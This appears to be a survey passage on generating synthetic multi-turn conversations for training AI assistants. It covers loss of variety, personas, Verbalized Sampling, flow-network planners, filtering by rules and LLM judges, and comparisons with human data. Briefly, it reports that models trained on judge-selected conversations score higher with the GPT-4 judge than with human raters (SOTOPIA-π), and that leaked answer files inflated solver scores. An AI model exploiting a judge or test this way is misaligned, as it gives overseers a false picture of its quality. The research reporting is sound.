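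Zhang and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, continue poems at successive stages of its training, and measured the variety of the results by average embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. The largest drop came before any training on preference data, so typicality bias in preferences can't be the whole explanation.

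*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce more varied text than the human text they are supposed to match, so narrowing is not inevitable. Supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower variety toward the target, depending on the model and the data.

### Different models, similar answers

Using several models may add less variety than expected, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

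The lower end of that range is about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for different ideas, so it isn't evidence of copying. Their stronger evidence of similarity comes from the content of the answers. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers.

It is unknown whether people's answers would vary more. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither group of researchers has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

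These single replies suggest that adding a second model to self-play may bring less variety than expected. They don't show how much two models would differ over a whole conversation, where each message also depends on the partner's messages.

### Personas and attributes

A persona changes the prompt for each conversation, so it should increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simple persona, telling the models to act as a poet known for surprising imagery. Across 12 topics, the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

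The ideas changed less than the wording. Among answers that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. There were also many more answers that the model could not classify.

Every answer in that test used the same persona. Self-play normally uses many personas, which should make the conversations more varied, but the simulated twins described earlier still resembled one another more than the real people whose profiles they were given. In the essay study, Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and the models still repeated supporting arguments more often than people did.

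A persona can specify that a customer is an impatient nurse, but the model still determines how that nurse behaves and may always generate the most typical behaviour.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks for several replies, each with a probability, instead of one. A program then selects one of them. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical answer to any prompt, which is a familiar joke if the prompt is "tell me a joke" but a varied list if the prompt requests a distribution of jokes.

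In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. Human raters scored how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that adding probabilities to the request helps. In its test of questions with many correct answers, asking GPT-4o for all of them produced 92.8% of the correct answers within 100 attempts. Adding probabilities reduced this to 87.2%, though it helped slightly with the smaller Llama 8B.

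Most of Zhang and colleagues' tests used single replies, but one used whole conversations. It drew on PersuasionForGood, a dataset of human dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The researchers had models play the potential donor in 200 of these dialogues, with GPT-4.1 as the persuader. At every turn, the donor model proposed several replies, and the program picked one either at random or according to the probabilities the model had stated.

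The resulting donations were distributed more like human donations than those produced by ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on real donors' messages. The simulated donors also resisted more and changed their minds more, though their language remained more complex than people's. The researchers measured variety in meaning by comparing a donor's messages within one dialogue, so only the spread of donations shows that the dialogues differed from one another realistically.

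The method requires more computation because the model writes several replies per turn and the program discards all but one. It can improve training, at least for mathematics. Without fine-tuning, models averaged 32.8% on three tests. Fine-tuning them on 1,000 synthetic problems lowered the average to 30.6% when the problems came from direct requests, but raised it to 34.3% when they came from a plain list and to 37.5% when they came from the best version of Verbalized Sampling.

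Other remedies change how the model that generates the data is trained. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that trains on many valid answers to the same request and another that favours good but rare replies when selecting preference data. Both methods require control over training, which a developer using a commercial model doesn't have.

### Planning the moves before the words

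If generated conversations tend to repeat the same sequence of events, a developer can choose the sequence first and then have a language model write the conversation from it. M2M chose the sequences with hand-written rules. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) learned them from real conversations.

The study used two datasets. MathMentorDB contains tutoring sessions, of which 2,500 were used for training and 1,000 for evaluation. ESConv contains conversations in which one person gives another emotional support, with 1,040 used for training and 260 for evaluation. Each message in both datasets is labelled with the conversational move it makes, such as asking a question, giving a hint or expressing understanding.

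The planner is a generative flow network, a small neural network that builds a sequence one move at a time. It aims to produce each complete sequence *x* with a probability proportional to its reward, *R*(*x*). Training minimises

(log *Z* + Σ log *P*(move | earlier moves) − log *R*(*x*))²,

where *Z* is a single number that the network also learns. If this loss is zero for every sequence, the probability of generating *x* is exactly *R*(*x*)/*Z*. Suppose one tutoring plan has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise its average reward by always choosing the first plan, while the flow network should choose it three times out of four.

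Part of the reward depends on how well the whole sequence of moves matches the features of real conversations, allowing for several typical kinds of conversation instead of a single average. The rest depends on how often each move follows the previous one in the real data. After sampling a plan, the program passes it to GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which writes a message for each move.

Asthana and colleagues generated 1,500 conversations per method and dataset with each of the two writing models. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also prompted the language models directly, giving them three real examples and a scenario. The table shows the tutoring results with GPT-5.6 Terra:

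| Measure | Real conversations | Flow network | Reinforcement learning | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from real move patterns (lower is better) | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.267 | 0.367 |
| Separation by a classifier, 0–100 (lower is better) | 2.0 | 81.1 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Same, without message lengths and counts | 1.7 | 65.1 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Closeness to real conversations (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
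| Coverage of real conversations (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The divergence compares which move comes next, given the previous move and who is speaking. The comparison with reinforcement learning is the most informative because both methods used the same network and reward. Reinforcement learning produced conversations almost as close to real ones, but it concentrated on one type and missed most of the others. Maximising a score for realism therefore removed much of the variety.

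A classifier could still easily tell the flow network's conversations from real ones. Some of the difference came from the writing model, Gemini. When Gemini wrote out move sequences taken from real conversations, the classifier still scored 44.5, but only 2.7 when message lengths and counts were excluded. With the same exclusion, the classifier scored 65.1 on the flow network's conversations, so the network's plans also remained recognisably different from real ones.

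The direct-prompting test included a smaller trial of attribute conditioning in whole tutoring conversations. Adding a scenario that specified the number of turns and whether the problem was resolved made features such as the length of a student's confusion more realistic, and the classifier's score for those features fell from 71.0 to 47.9. But its overall score barely changed, from 98.7 to 98.4. Choosing the examples in proportion to the real mix of conversation types didn't improve the overall score either, which was 98.6.

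The flow network was less successful with emotional-support conversations. It again matched the real move patterns best, with a divergence of 0.015 compared with 0.108 for reinforcement learning and 0.067 for direct prompting of GPT-5.6 Terra, and it also had the highest coverage. However, 41.0% of its conversations were farther from the training data than nearly all real ones, compared with 12.3% for direct prompting, so some of the added variety was unlike anything in the data.

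Asthana and colleagues tested how useful the generated tutoring sessions were by training simple classifiers on them and applying the classifiers to real sessions. For predicting whether a student's confusion had been resolved, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.65 with training data from the flow network, 0.50 with data from direct prompting, and 0.79 with real data. For predicting a student's moment of insight, the scores were almost equal, at 0.72 for the flow network and 0.71 for direct prompting. The researchers didn't train an assistant on any of the conversations.

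The evaluation favours the planner in two ways. First, it measures realism with the same hand-designed features as the planner's reward, which gives the planner an advantage over direct prompting, though not over reinforcement learning. Second, it counts the moves in the plan without checking whether the written messages carry them out. If the plan called for a hint and the language model gave away the answer, the conversation would still count as containing a hint.

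The method also needs a list of conversational moves and a large set of real conversations labelled with them, so it doesn't solve the cold-start problem for a developer without users.

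## How generated conversations are filtered

Developers usually generate more conversations than they need and train on only some of them. A filter can mistakenly keep a faulty conversation or discard a good one. Developers may notice the first mistake later, when the trained assistant repeats the fault. The second is easy to miss because nobody normally reads the discarded conversations, and it can undo the variety that developers created with personas and plans.

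### Format rules and duplicate removal

The filters that need the least computation are ordinary programs that check a conversation's form. In *APIGen-MT*, Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) first rejected any task whose tool calls were not valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Ulmer and colleagues used models that often started writing the other speaker's lines as well, so their program stopped a message when the other speaker's name appeared. It then deleted leftover fragments, unfinished sentences and stray code.

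Such rules can't detect false replies, and they sometimes damage good conversations. Ulmer and colleagues' program ended a conversation when it found phrases such as "goodbye", or when a language model classified the latest exchange as an ending. For one character, a tavern owner, the language model often classified an exchange as an ending too early, and the shortened conversations counted as failures.

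Filtering by length can remove the messages that sound most human. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) cleaned transcripts of real cardiology consultations to use as seeds. They removed greetings and small talk, and considered removing any utterance of fewer than three tokens that contained no medical term. That makes sense for collecting symptoms, but a similar rule for customer service would mostly remove messages that sound human, because people in the τ-bench comparison sent very short messages far more often than GPT-4o did.

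Exact duplicates are easy to find, but finding near-duplicates requires a similarity cut-off. A cut-off based on shared words misses conversations that repeat the same events in new wording, while one based on embeddings can treat conversations that express different ideas as duplicates. Removing duplicates also changes the proportions of a dataset. If 300 of a shop's 1,000 customers ask where their parcel is in almost the same words, keeping only one of those conversations makes the most common request as rare in the dataset as one made by a single customer.

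### Counting completed steps

Ulmer and colleagues ran an early controlled test of several filters on the same pool of conversations, set in a fantasy game. A 30-billion-parameter model played the client, such as a knight or a ghost, and a 7-billion-parameter model played the assistant, such as a doctor or a shopkeeper. Each assistant character had three workflows, with four, six and seven questions. A language model drafted the workflows and the researchers corrected them by hand.

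A workflow is a graph in which each expected answer leads to another question or to a closing line. For example, when a client wants a longsword, the shopkeeper asks what kind and then what the budget is. A client with 100 gold coins gets a steel sword, but the shopkeeper offers a dagger to one with 10. A program counted a step as completed whenever the assistant's message shared enough words with the workflow.

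The researchers generated about 9,000 dialogues and filtered them in different ways. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the assistant on each filtered set, then had each copy hold 100 new conversations. The table shows approximate numbers of dialogues, calculated from the published percentages. Diversity is one minus the average word overlap between conversations with the same assistant character.

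| Dialogues used for training | Approximate number | Steps completed | Reached an ending | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 2.15 | 26% | 0.69 |
| All | 9,000 | 2.22 | 29% | 0.60 |
| Random 10% | 900 | 2.15 | 24% | 0.62 |
| At least 4 steps | 1,600 | 2.30 | 27% | 0.64 |
| At least 5 steps | 700 | 2.41 | 32% | 0.63 |
| At least 6 steps | 180 | 2.11 | 22% | 0.64 |
| Best 10% | 900 | 2.37 | 30% | 0.63 |
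| Best 5% | 450 | 2.54 | 36% | 0.66 |
| Best 1% | 90 | 2.31 | 29% | 0.69 |

Training on the best 450 dialogues worked better than training on all 9,000. Training on only the best 90 lost more than half of that gain, presumably because 90 examples are too few to learn from. Raising the minimum from five steps to six had a similar effect.

The exact ranking is uncertain. The researchers repeated only the random selection, using three random seeds, and its results had a standard deviation of about 0.10 steps. With 100 test conversations per copy, the rise in completed conversations from 26% to 36% could also be due to chance. Even the best copy completed only about two and a half steps in workflows of four to seven questions.

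Ulmer and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to assistants that keep to the workflow, but the fine-tuning itself is a likelier cause. Diversity fell most with no filter, when the assistant followed the workflow hardly better than before. It generally fell less when the training set was smaller, and didn't fall at all with 90 dialogues, which fits because fine-tuning on less data changes a model less. The test is therefore poor evidence that selecting for quality reduces diversity.

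Nine people then rated 20 conversations from each of five versions of the assistant. They preferred the version trained on the best 5% on five of six questions. The improvement from the five-step filter did not show up in their ratings. They rated the version trained with that filter no better than the baselines, or worse, on success, following the workflow and overall quality. In one of its conversations, the assistant returned to its opening question halfway through and got stuck in a loop. Requiring a fixed number of steps also favours long workflows, since the shortest had only four questions, and this may have skewed the training set.

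The step counter missed steps that the assistant had reworded or taken out of order. Step completion was also sometimes the wrong measure of success. When the researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand, 28 had met the client's goal, although the conversations covered only 37% of their workflows on average. A filter based on steps would discard many of those successes.

In one conversation, a ghost asks a doctor for a fever remedy. The doctor asks for its temperature, the ghost replies that it doesn't have one, and the doctor keeps asking questions that a ghost can't answer. It may be right to remove this conversation, because the doctor handled it badly. But such a filter would probably also remove a conversation in which the doctor handled the ghost well, because the workflow has no path for a patient who can't answer the standard questions.

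### Checking what the tools did

Later work on assistants with tools avoided much of this trouble by fixing the correct result before the conversation starts. Prabhakar and colleagues did this for the shop and airline in τ-bench:

1. A language model proposes a task, which consists of a customer's request, the correct tool calls and any information that the assistant must give.
2. A program runs the tool calls in a simulated shop or airline, records what changes in the database and tests the result against the company's policies.
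3. Several language models score the task 0 or 1 for correctness, completeness, satisfaction and creativity, and the majority decides each score.
4. GPT-4o plays the assistant in a conversation with a simulated customer. A program keeps the conversation only if the final database and the assistant's answers match the expected ones.

The policy tests run on the whole sequence of calls because permitted actions can conflict, such as returning and cancelling the same order. When a task fails, the generator receives an explanation and tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. This feedback raised the share of tasks that passed from 28% to 70%. In the last step, 67% of conversations passed. Each task had up to three attempts, and the researchers kept every distinct successful conversation.

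A check of the database's final state would catch a refund for the wrong kettle, however well the assistant worded its messages, but it would miss faults that don't change the database. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares models on a task in which a customer wants to exchange an item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 first looked the customer up by email address, which the task didn't require, while GPT-5 used the customer's name and postcode straight away. The check would accept both approaches because lookups don't change the database, and a model trained on the accepted conversations could learn the unnecessary step.

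Kimi-K2 also shares Claude's tendency to use replies such as "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", and *When Agents Look the Same* raises the possibility that it inherited these habits. Similarity alone can't prove that, but such habits could spread from one model to another through data that passes every check on the outcome.

The check also discards good conversations. If the kettle customer decides halfway through to keep the kettle and accept a discount, the final database no longer matches the planned refund, even if the assistant did everything right. Prabhakar and colleagues discard all failed conversations, though they suggest that future work could use them as contrasting examples in training.

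Prabhakar and colleagues also filtered the simulated customer's messages. For each turn, the program generated four possible messages, and a language model scored them from 0 to 10 for how well they matched the task. Under the published scoring instructions, messages with correct order or personal details get full marks, and unhelpful ones, such as "I don't remember", get lower marks. In a test on the shop tasks, GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0% with this customer, and its results varied less between trials. The researchers present this as greater stability, but the filtering also made the customer easier to serve, and simulated customers are already more helpful than real ones.

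*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added a test of the checking program itself. An AI agent wrote research problems, not conversations, each with a reference solution and grading criteria. A program first graded the reference solution and sent the problem back for repair if the score was below 0.9, which catches problems that nobody could pass. Five language-model judges then looked for other faults. In one case, they found that supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, which explained why the models solving the problems had nearly perfect scores. Similarly, a self-play conversation in which the customer tells the assistant exactly which refund to issue would pass every database check but teach the assistant very little.

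### Language models as judges

Programs can't check whether a reply is clear or considerate, so developers often ask an LLM judge to score conversations against a written rubric. The result depends partly on how they combine the scores, because an average can hide a dangerous reply. If nine replies score 9 out of 10 for safety and the dangerous one scores 1, the average is still 8.2.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) selected conversations for safety training by keeping only those whose least safe reply passed a safety threshold and whose average helpfulness passed another. They write that this removes conversations with unsafe or unhelpful content at any point. That isn't quite right for helpfulness, because a conversation with one useless reply can still have a high enough average to pass.

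In the medical study, Li and colleagues used both rules and a model judge to check the conversations. They created 5,120 patient profiles from 256 real consultations about suspected heart disease, and two language models used the profiles to generate conversations between a doctor and a patient. Programs checked that the doctor had asked the required questions in the right order and that the patient's account was consistent. A small model, GLM-4-9B, then scored each conversation from 1 to 10. If a conversation scored below 7.2, a language model rewrote the faulty messages, and each new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The final set had 9,714 conversations.

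The researchers chose 7.2 because it was GLM-4-9B's average score for real conversations. Some real conversations therefore fall below the threshold, about half if the scores are roughly symmetric. This is partly because the rubric deducts points when patients diagnose themselves or shift the reported start of their symptoms by more than a month. Real patients do both, and a doctor's assistant needs practice handling these behaviors.

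To compare judges with people, Li and colleagues had three medical experts and another model, DeepSeek-V2, rate 50 real and 50 synthetic conversations on four criteria:

| Rater | Real conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9.67–10 | 7.51–8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78–9.18 | 8.40–9.06 |

The experts saw a clear difference between the two kinds, but DeepSeek-V2 scored them almost alike. A filter based on its scores would therefore be unlikely to remove what the experts disliked.

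The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the study, human ratings of conversations made by the same method range from 9.17 to 9.56, which would leave little difference between real and synthetic conversations. The study also reports strong agreement between the human raters and the model, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The experts could probably also recognise the real conversations by their length, because these averaged 34 turns and varied widely, while nearly all the synthetic ones had around 42.

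The filtering seemed to help somewhat. In that other comparison, human ratings without the checks and rewriting ranged from 8.71 to 9.03, about 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than with them, depending on the criterion.

Automated evaluation can agree closely with people overall but still be weak at a specific task. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared their automated judges with human experts at ByteDance. On 200 examples, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the experts' scores for dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use. But a separate model trained to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, was correct only 82.6% of the time.

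If 200 of 1,000 replies contained a hallucination and the detector were equally accurate on good and bad replies, it would catch 165 of the bad replies and miss 35. It would also reject 139 of the 800 good ones. The hallucination rate would fall from 20% to 5% among the remaining 696 replies, but the filter would remove nearly one good reply for every bad one. If the detector makes most of its mistakes on unusual questions, the good replies it removes will mostly be answers to those questions.

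Gao and colleagues' training results show that models can get worse on a criterion that selection leaves out. They selected good replies, rewrote more using feedback on dialogue quality, and fine-tuned three models on the result. One, a commercial model that also judged quality, improved from 3.28 to 3.81 out of 5 in dialogue quality, but its hallucination rate on a set of difficult cases rose from 23.7% to 43.9%. The rate also rose in the two smaller models, from 45.3% to 50.3% and from 41.4% to 48.4%.

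The same training changed how the models reasoned before answering, so the selection may not be the only cause. In a later stage, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty for hallucinations, and the commercial model's rate fell to 19.7%.

### Models trained on a judge's scores

A judge can also become less reliable once a model has trained on conversations the judge selected. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *SOTOPIA-π*, using role-played social situations. Each character has a private goal, such as persuading a friend to come on a trip, and GPT-4 rates how far the character achieved it on a scale from 0 to 10.

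The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, in three ways. One version learned from highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4, and another from highly rated conversations between two copies of itself. The third did both in that order. Each version then talked to GPT-3.5 in the same 14 difficult situations, and GPT-4 and human raters scored 28 conversations per version:

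| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, no extra training | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training on both kinds of conversation raised the score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings, nearly closing the gap with GPT-4 itself. In human ratings the gain was 1.40 points, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance with so few conversations. GPT-4 also wrongly rated the model trained only on GPT-4's conversations above GPT-3.5, which people rated higher.

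One explanation is that the models learned to produce features that GPT-4 scores more highly than people do. GPT-4 may also favour writing that resembles its own, though it overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points. Either way, a developer who uses the same judge to select training data and test the trained model will tend to overestimate the improvement. Wang and colleagues found the problem because they paid people to rate some of the conversations.

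### How filters remove rare conversations

A filter can raise average quality and still remove most of the valid conversations of a rare kind. Suppose a shop generates 1,000 conversations. In 900, the customer asks for a routine refund, and 720 of these are valid. In the other 100, the customer gives the wrong order number and corrects it later, and 60 of these are valid. The judge often mistakes the correction for a contradiction and gives the conversation a low score.

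The shop wants to keep 600 conversations. It could take the 600 with the highest scores, or it could use a quota and take the best 60% of each kind. The numbers are invented:

| | All 1,000 | Highest 600 scores | Best 60% of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refunds (valid) | 900 (720) | 590 (560) | 540 (515) |
| Corrected order numbers (valid) | 100 (60) | 10 (8) | 60 (42) |
| Valid share of the whole set | 78% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
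| Share with a corrected order number | 10% | 1.7% | 10% |

Keeping the highest-scoring conversations raises the valid share from 78% to 94.7%, but discards 52 of the 60 valid conversations about wrong order numbers. The quota keeps the original proportions, with overall quality only about two percentage points lower. Most of that drop comes from the rare conversations about wrong order numbers, where 18 of the 60 kept are faulty, so the assistant learns to handle this problem from examples of which almost a third are bad.

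Wang and colleagues used quotas for a similar reason. In early experiments, a single threshold needed careful adjustment, brought little improvement and worked poorly when tasks differed in difficulty. When the model trained on its own conversations, they kept the best 20% for each task. For GPT-4's conversations, they kept the best two per task for each character, then added others with good enough scores. This keeps every task in the training set, even if all ten attempts at it went badly.

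Quotas also require a list of kinds, which a developer without users has to guess. An alternative is to select conversations one at a time and reward each candidate for differing from those already selected. A simple version gives each candidate the score

quality + λ × distance to the most similar conversation already kept,

where λ sets how much difference is worth. Three invented candidates show how the choice of λ matters:

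| Candidate | Quality | Distance | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another routine refund | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Corrected order number | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Garbled conversation | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 1.35 |

With λ at zero, the program picks another refund conversation. At 0.5 it picks the one with the corrected order number, as the shop would want, but at 1 it picks the garbled one, which differs most from the others. A minimum quality score would exclude the garbled conversation, but it could also exclude valid ones that the judge wrongly scores low. The distance measure can also mislead if it responds mainly to topic, because it will then rate a toaster refund as more novel than a conversation in which a kettle customer behaves in a new way.

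The shop could instead generate more of the rare kind of conversation and filter strictly. In the first example, 10 of the 100 conversations with a corrected order number were among the highest scoring, and 8 of those 10 were valid. At the same rate, generating 500 would yield 50, of which 40 would be valid. That takes five times as much computation for this kind of conversation, and the ones kept would still be those that were easiest for the judge to follow, perhaps those in which the customer corrects the number immediately and apologises. Having a person read all 100 of the original conversations would keep more of the awkward ones, but it would require some of the human work that self-play was meant to replace.

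## Models trained on self-play compared with models trained on human conversations

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on human conversations and the other on an equal amount of self-play conversation about the same subjects, then have people use both without knowing which was which. Studies rarely do all of this, which is one reason their results disagree.

### Equal amounts of human and generated conversation

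*PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison using social chat. One researcher spent about 45 minutes writing ten conversations between two characters, Alice and Bob. For each new conversation, a program gave OPT-30B, an openly available language model, three of these examples, a topic and some background (Alice loves cats, Bob is more of a dog person). OPT-30B then wrote the whole conversation in one pass, so this was not two-agent self-play. The researchers wrote background for 315 subtopics by hand and generated 5,592 conversations.

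The study then fine-tuned three copies of BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, one on the generated conversations and one on each of two human datasets, DailyDialog and Topical Chat, with the same number of examples for each. People chatted with each copy and rated it. The copy trained on generated conversations got the highest rating for naturalness (3.68, compared with 3.52 for DailyDialog and 3.57 for Topical Chat) and the lowest for intelligence (3.24, compared with 3.41 and 3.55). The only statistically significant difference was that people found the Topical Chat copy more interesting.

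This test was fairer than many later ones because the copies were trained on equal amounts of data and rated by people. But the lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the copies were equally good. BlenderBot had already learned to chat from human conversations, and people didn't rate an untuned copy. The three may have scored alike because the extra training changed them very little.

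Chen and colleagues also measured how well each copy predicted human conversations from a dataset it had not trained on. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the real text a higher probability. On DailyDialog, perplexity was 87 after training on generated conversations and 120 after training on Topical Chat. On Topical Chat, it was 37 after training on generated conversations and 43 after training on DailyDialog. By this measure, training on the generated data prepared the chatbot for unfamiliar human conversation better than training on the other human dataset did. The DailyDialog result is weaker evidence for this, because the researchers had modelled the format of their examples on DailyDialog.

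Human data gave better results than model-written data in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million parameters from scratch on transcripts of young children talking with their caregivers, then used preference tuning to improve its replies in the child's role. In one version, the preferred reply was what the child had really said. In the other, Llama-3.2-3B wrote the preferred reply after being told to answer like a typical child. The rejected reply in both versions was something a child had said in a different conversation. Each version used 245,480 tokens.

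The test measured how often the model gave a child's real reply a higher probability than an unrelated reply of the same length. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.4% after training on real replies, but only to 64.9% after training on generated ones.

Training on the real replies gave the model a large advantage, because the test pairs came from the same transcripts as the real training pairs and were built the same way. When Llama wrote the preferred replies, the model could learn to prefer tidy sentences to a child's fragments without learning which reply fitted the conversation. That would not help in the test, where children had said both replies. Consistent with this explanation, the model separated preferred from rejected replies more sharply during training when Llama had written the preferred ones.

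Real replies also gave better results on a measure unrelated to the transcripts. A score for how well the model's predictions matched people's eye movements while reading fell from 3.88 to 3.57 with real replies and to 1.16 with generated ones. Still, the experiment is weak evidence about self-play, because the caregiver's words were always human and the language model wrote a single reply, which no second agent answered.

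Lv and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on about 6,300 sessions between simulated users and an assistant with tools, and another copy on the same amount of data made from their own logs of real users. On their benchmark, the original model scored 76.2%, the copy trained with simulated users scored 80.3%, and the copy trained on the logs scored 75.6%.

Real users seem to do worse in this comparison, in which the researchers replayed their messages as a fixed script that could not adapt to what the assistant did in the new session. For example, a user's "no, the other file" might now correct a mistake that the assistant hadn't made. The copy therefore learned from human messages in conversations that no human had taken part in. Lv and colleagues reasonably conclude that a simulated user that can adapt adds something a fixed script lacks, but the result doesn't show that simulated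 users are better than real ones who can respond.

The test also favoured training on simulated users. Its 138 tasks used another simulated user that revealed information gradually and sometimes contradicted its earlier statements, much as the training simulator did. The researchers mark the gain over the original model as statistically significant, but not the gap between the two trained copies.

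Training on about the same amount of data from other generated datasets did not help. The overall score fell by 2.7 percentage points with conversations from APIGen-MT, a drop that could be due to chance, and by 5.5 points with single-turn tool requests from ToolACE. More data alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. A close match between the training data and the test might partly explain it, because the gains were smaller on other tests. The score rose by 1.4 points on separate tasks from Claw-Eval, the collection on which the researchers built their benchmark. On an independent test of tool use scored by fixed rules, a version trained with a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources improved from 63.0% to 65.3%.

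### Adding generated conversations to a trained assistant

Graf and colleagues asked whether training on some longer conversations would help an assistant trained mostly on single questions. They compared two ways of generating these conversations, both starting from real first messages in WildChat.

In the main method, GPT-4.1 wrote the user's messages without seeing any replies. Given the request "How do I descale a kettle?", it might write related questions such as "What is limescale?", or reword the request as a dissatisfied user would. A program then combined these messages into a conversation, with the original request last. In self-talk, the simulated user saw each reply and could change its instructions, ask for clarification or build on something the assistant had said.

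The table shows results for Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters. The "own replies" column shows how often a reply late in a conversation beat the same model's reply to the same request asked alone. The next two columns show how often the model's replies beat GPT-4's replies to single requests, first when the model answered late in a conversation and then when it answered the request alone. The last two columns give results on tests of following precise instructions and of general knowledge.

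| Training | Own replies | GPT-4: late in conversation | GPT-4: asked alone | Instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, original data | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 with independent messages | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000, partly self-talk | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000, partly self-talk | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
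| Preference tuning, single-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 with independent messages | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 10,000, partly self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000, partly self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

All the additions improved replies late in a conversation. With 10,000 conversations, the sets without self-talk did slightly better on both multi-turn measures. Graf and colleagues conclude that independent messages make stronger training data than self-talk. The evidence is thin, because no model was trained on self-talk alone and the difference in the "own replies" column is at most one point.

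The test also resembles the independent messages, because its conversations consist of related questions that each make sense on their own. The researchers needed such questions so they could ask the final one both alone and at the end of a conversation. Self-talk could teach an assistant to handle messages that depend on an earlier reply, such as "make it shorter" or "what did you mean by that?", but this test can't measure that skill.

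The experiment also included no comparison with multi-turn conversations written by people. It shows that generated conversations can fill a gap in training data, but not whether they fill it as well as human ones would.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for instructions and knowledge by between 3.5 and 8.5 points, while preference tuning left them almost unchanged. Graf and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning depends more on the quality of the replies, because the model learns to copy them. Preference tuning only needs one reply to be better than the other.

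Another possible explanation is how the data was mixed. For preference tuning, the new conversations were added to the full set of single-turn pairs, and gains appeared even when the new conversations made up less than 5% of the mixture. Supervised fine-tuning appears to have continued on the new conversations alone. The single-turn pairs may have preserved the model's earlier skills during preference tuning. Repeating the supervised training with the original data mixed in would help separate the two explanations.

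### Mixing human and generated conversations

A developer who has some human conversations can train on both kinds. Li and colleagues did this in their medical study, combining 256 real consultations with 9,714 generated ones, so the real ones made up about 2.6% of the mixture. They set aside a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing, and fine-tuned three models to ask patients questions before an appointment:

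| Model | Effective coverage of the consultation | Repeated questions | Invalid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.5% → 46.8% | 79.6% → 19.3% | 90.1% → 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, 8 billion | 36.2% → 23.2% | 27.5% → 66.6% | 38.5% → 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, 14 billion | 29.3% → 44.7% | 30.6% → 7.6% | 45.3% → 32.4% |

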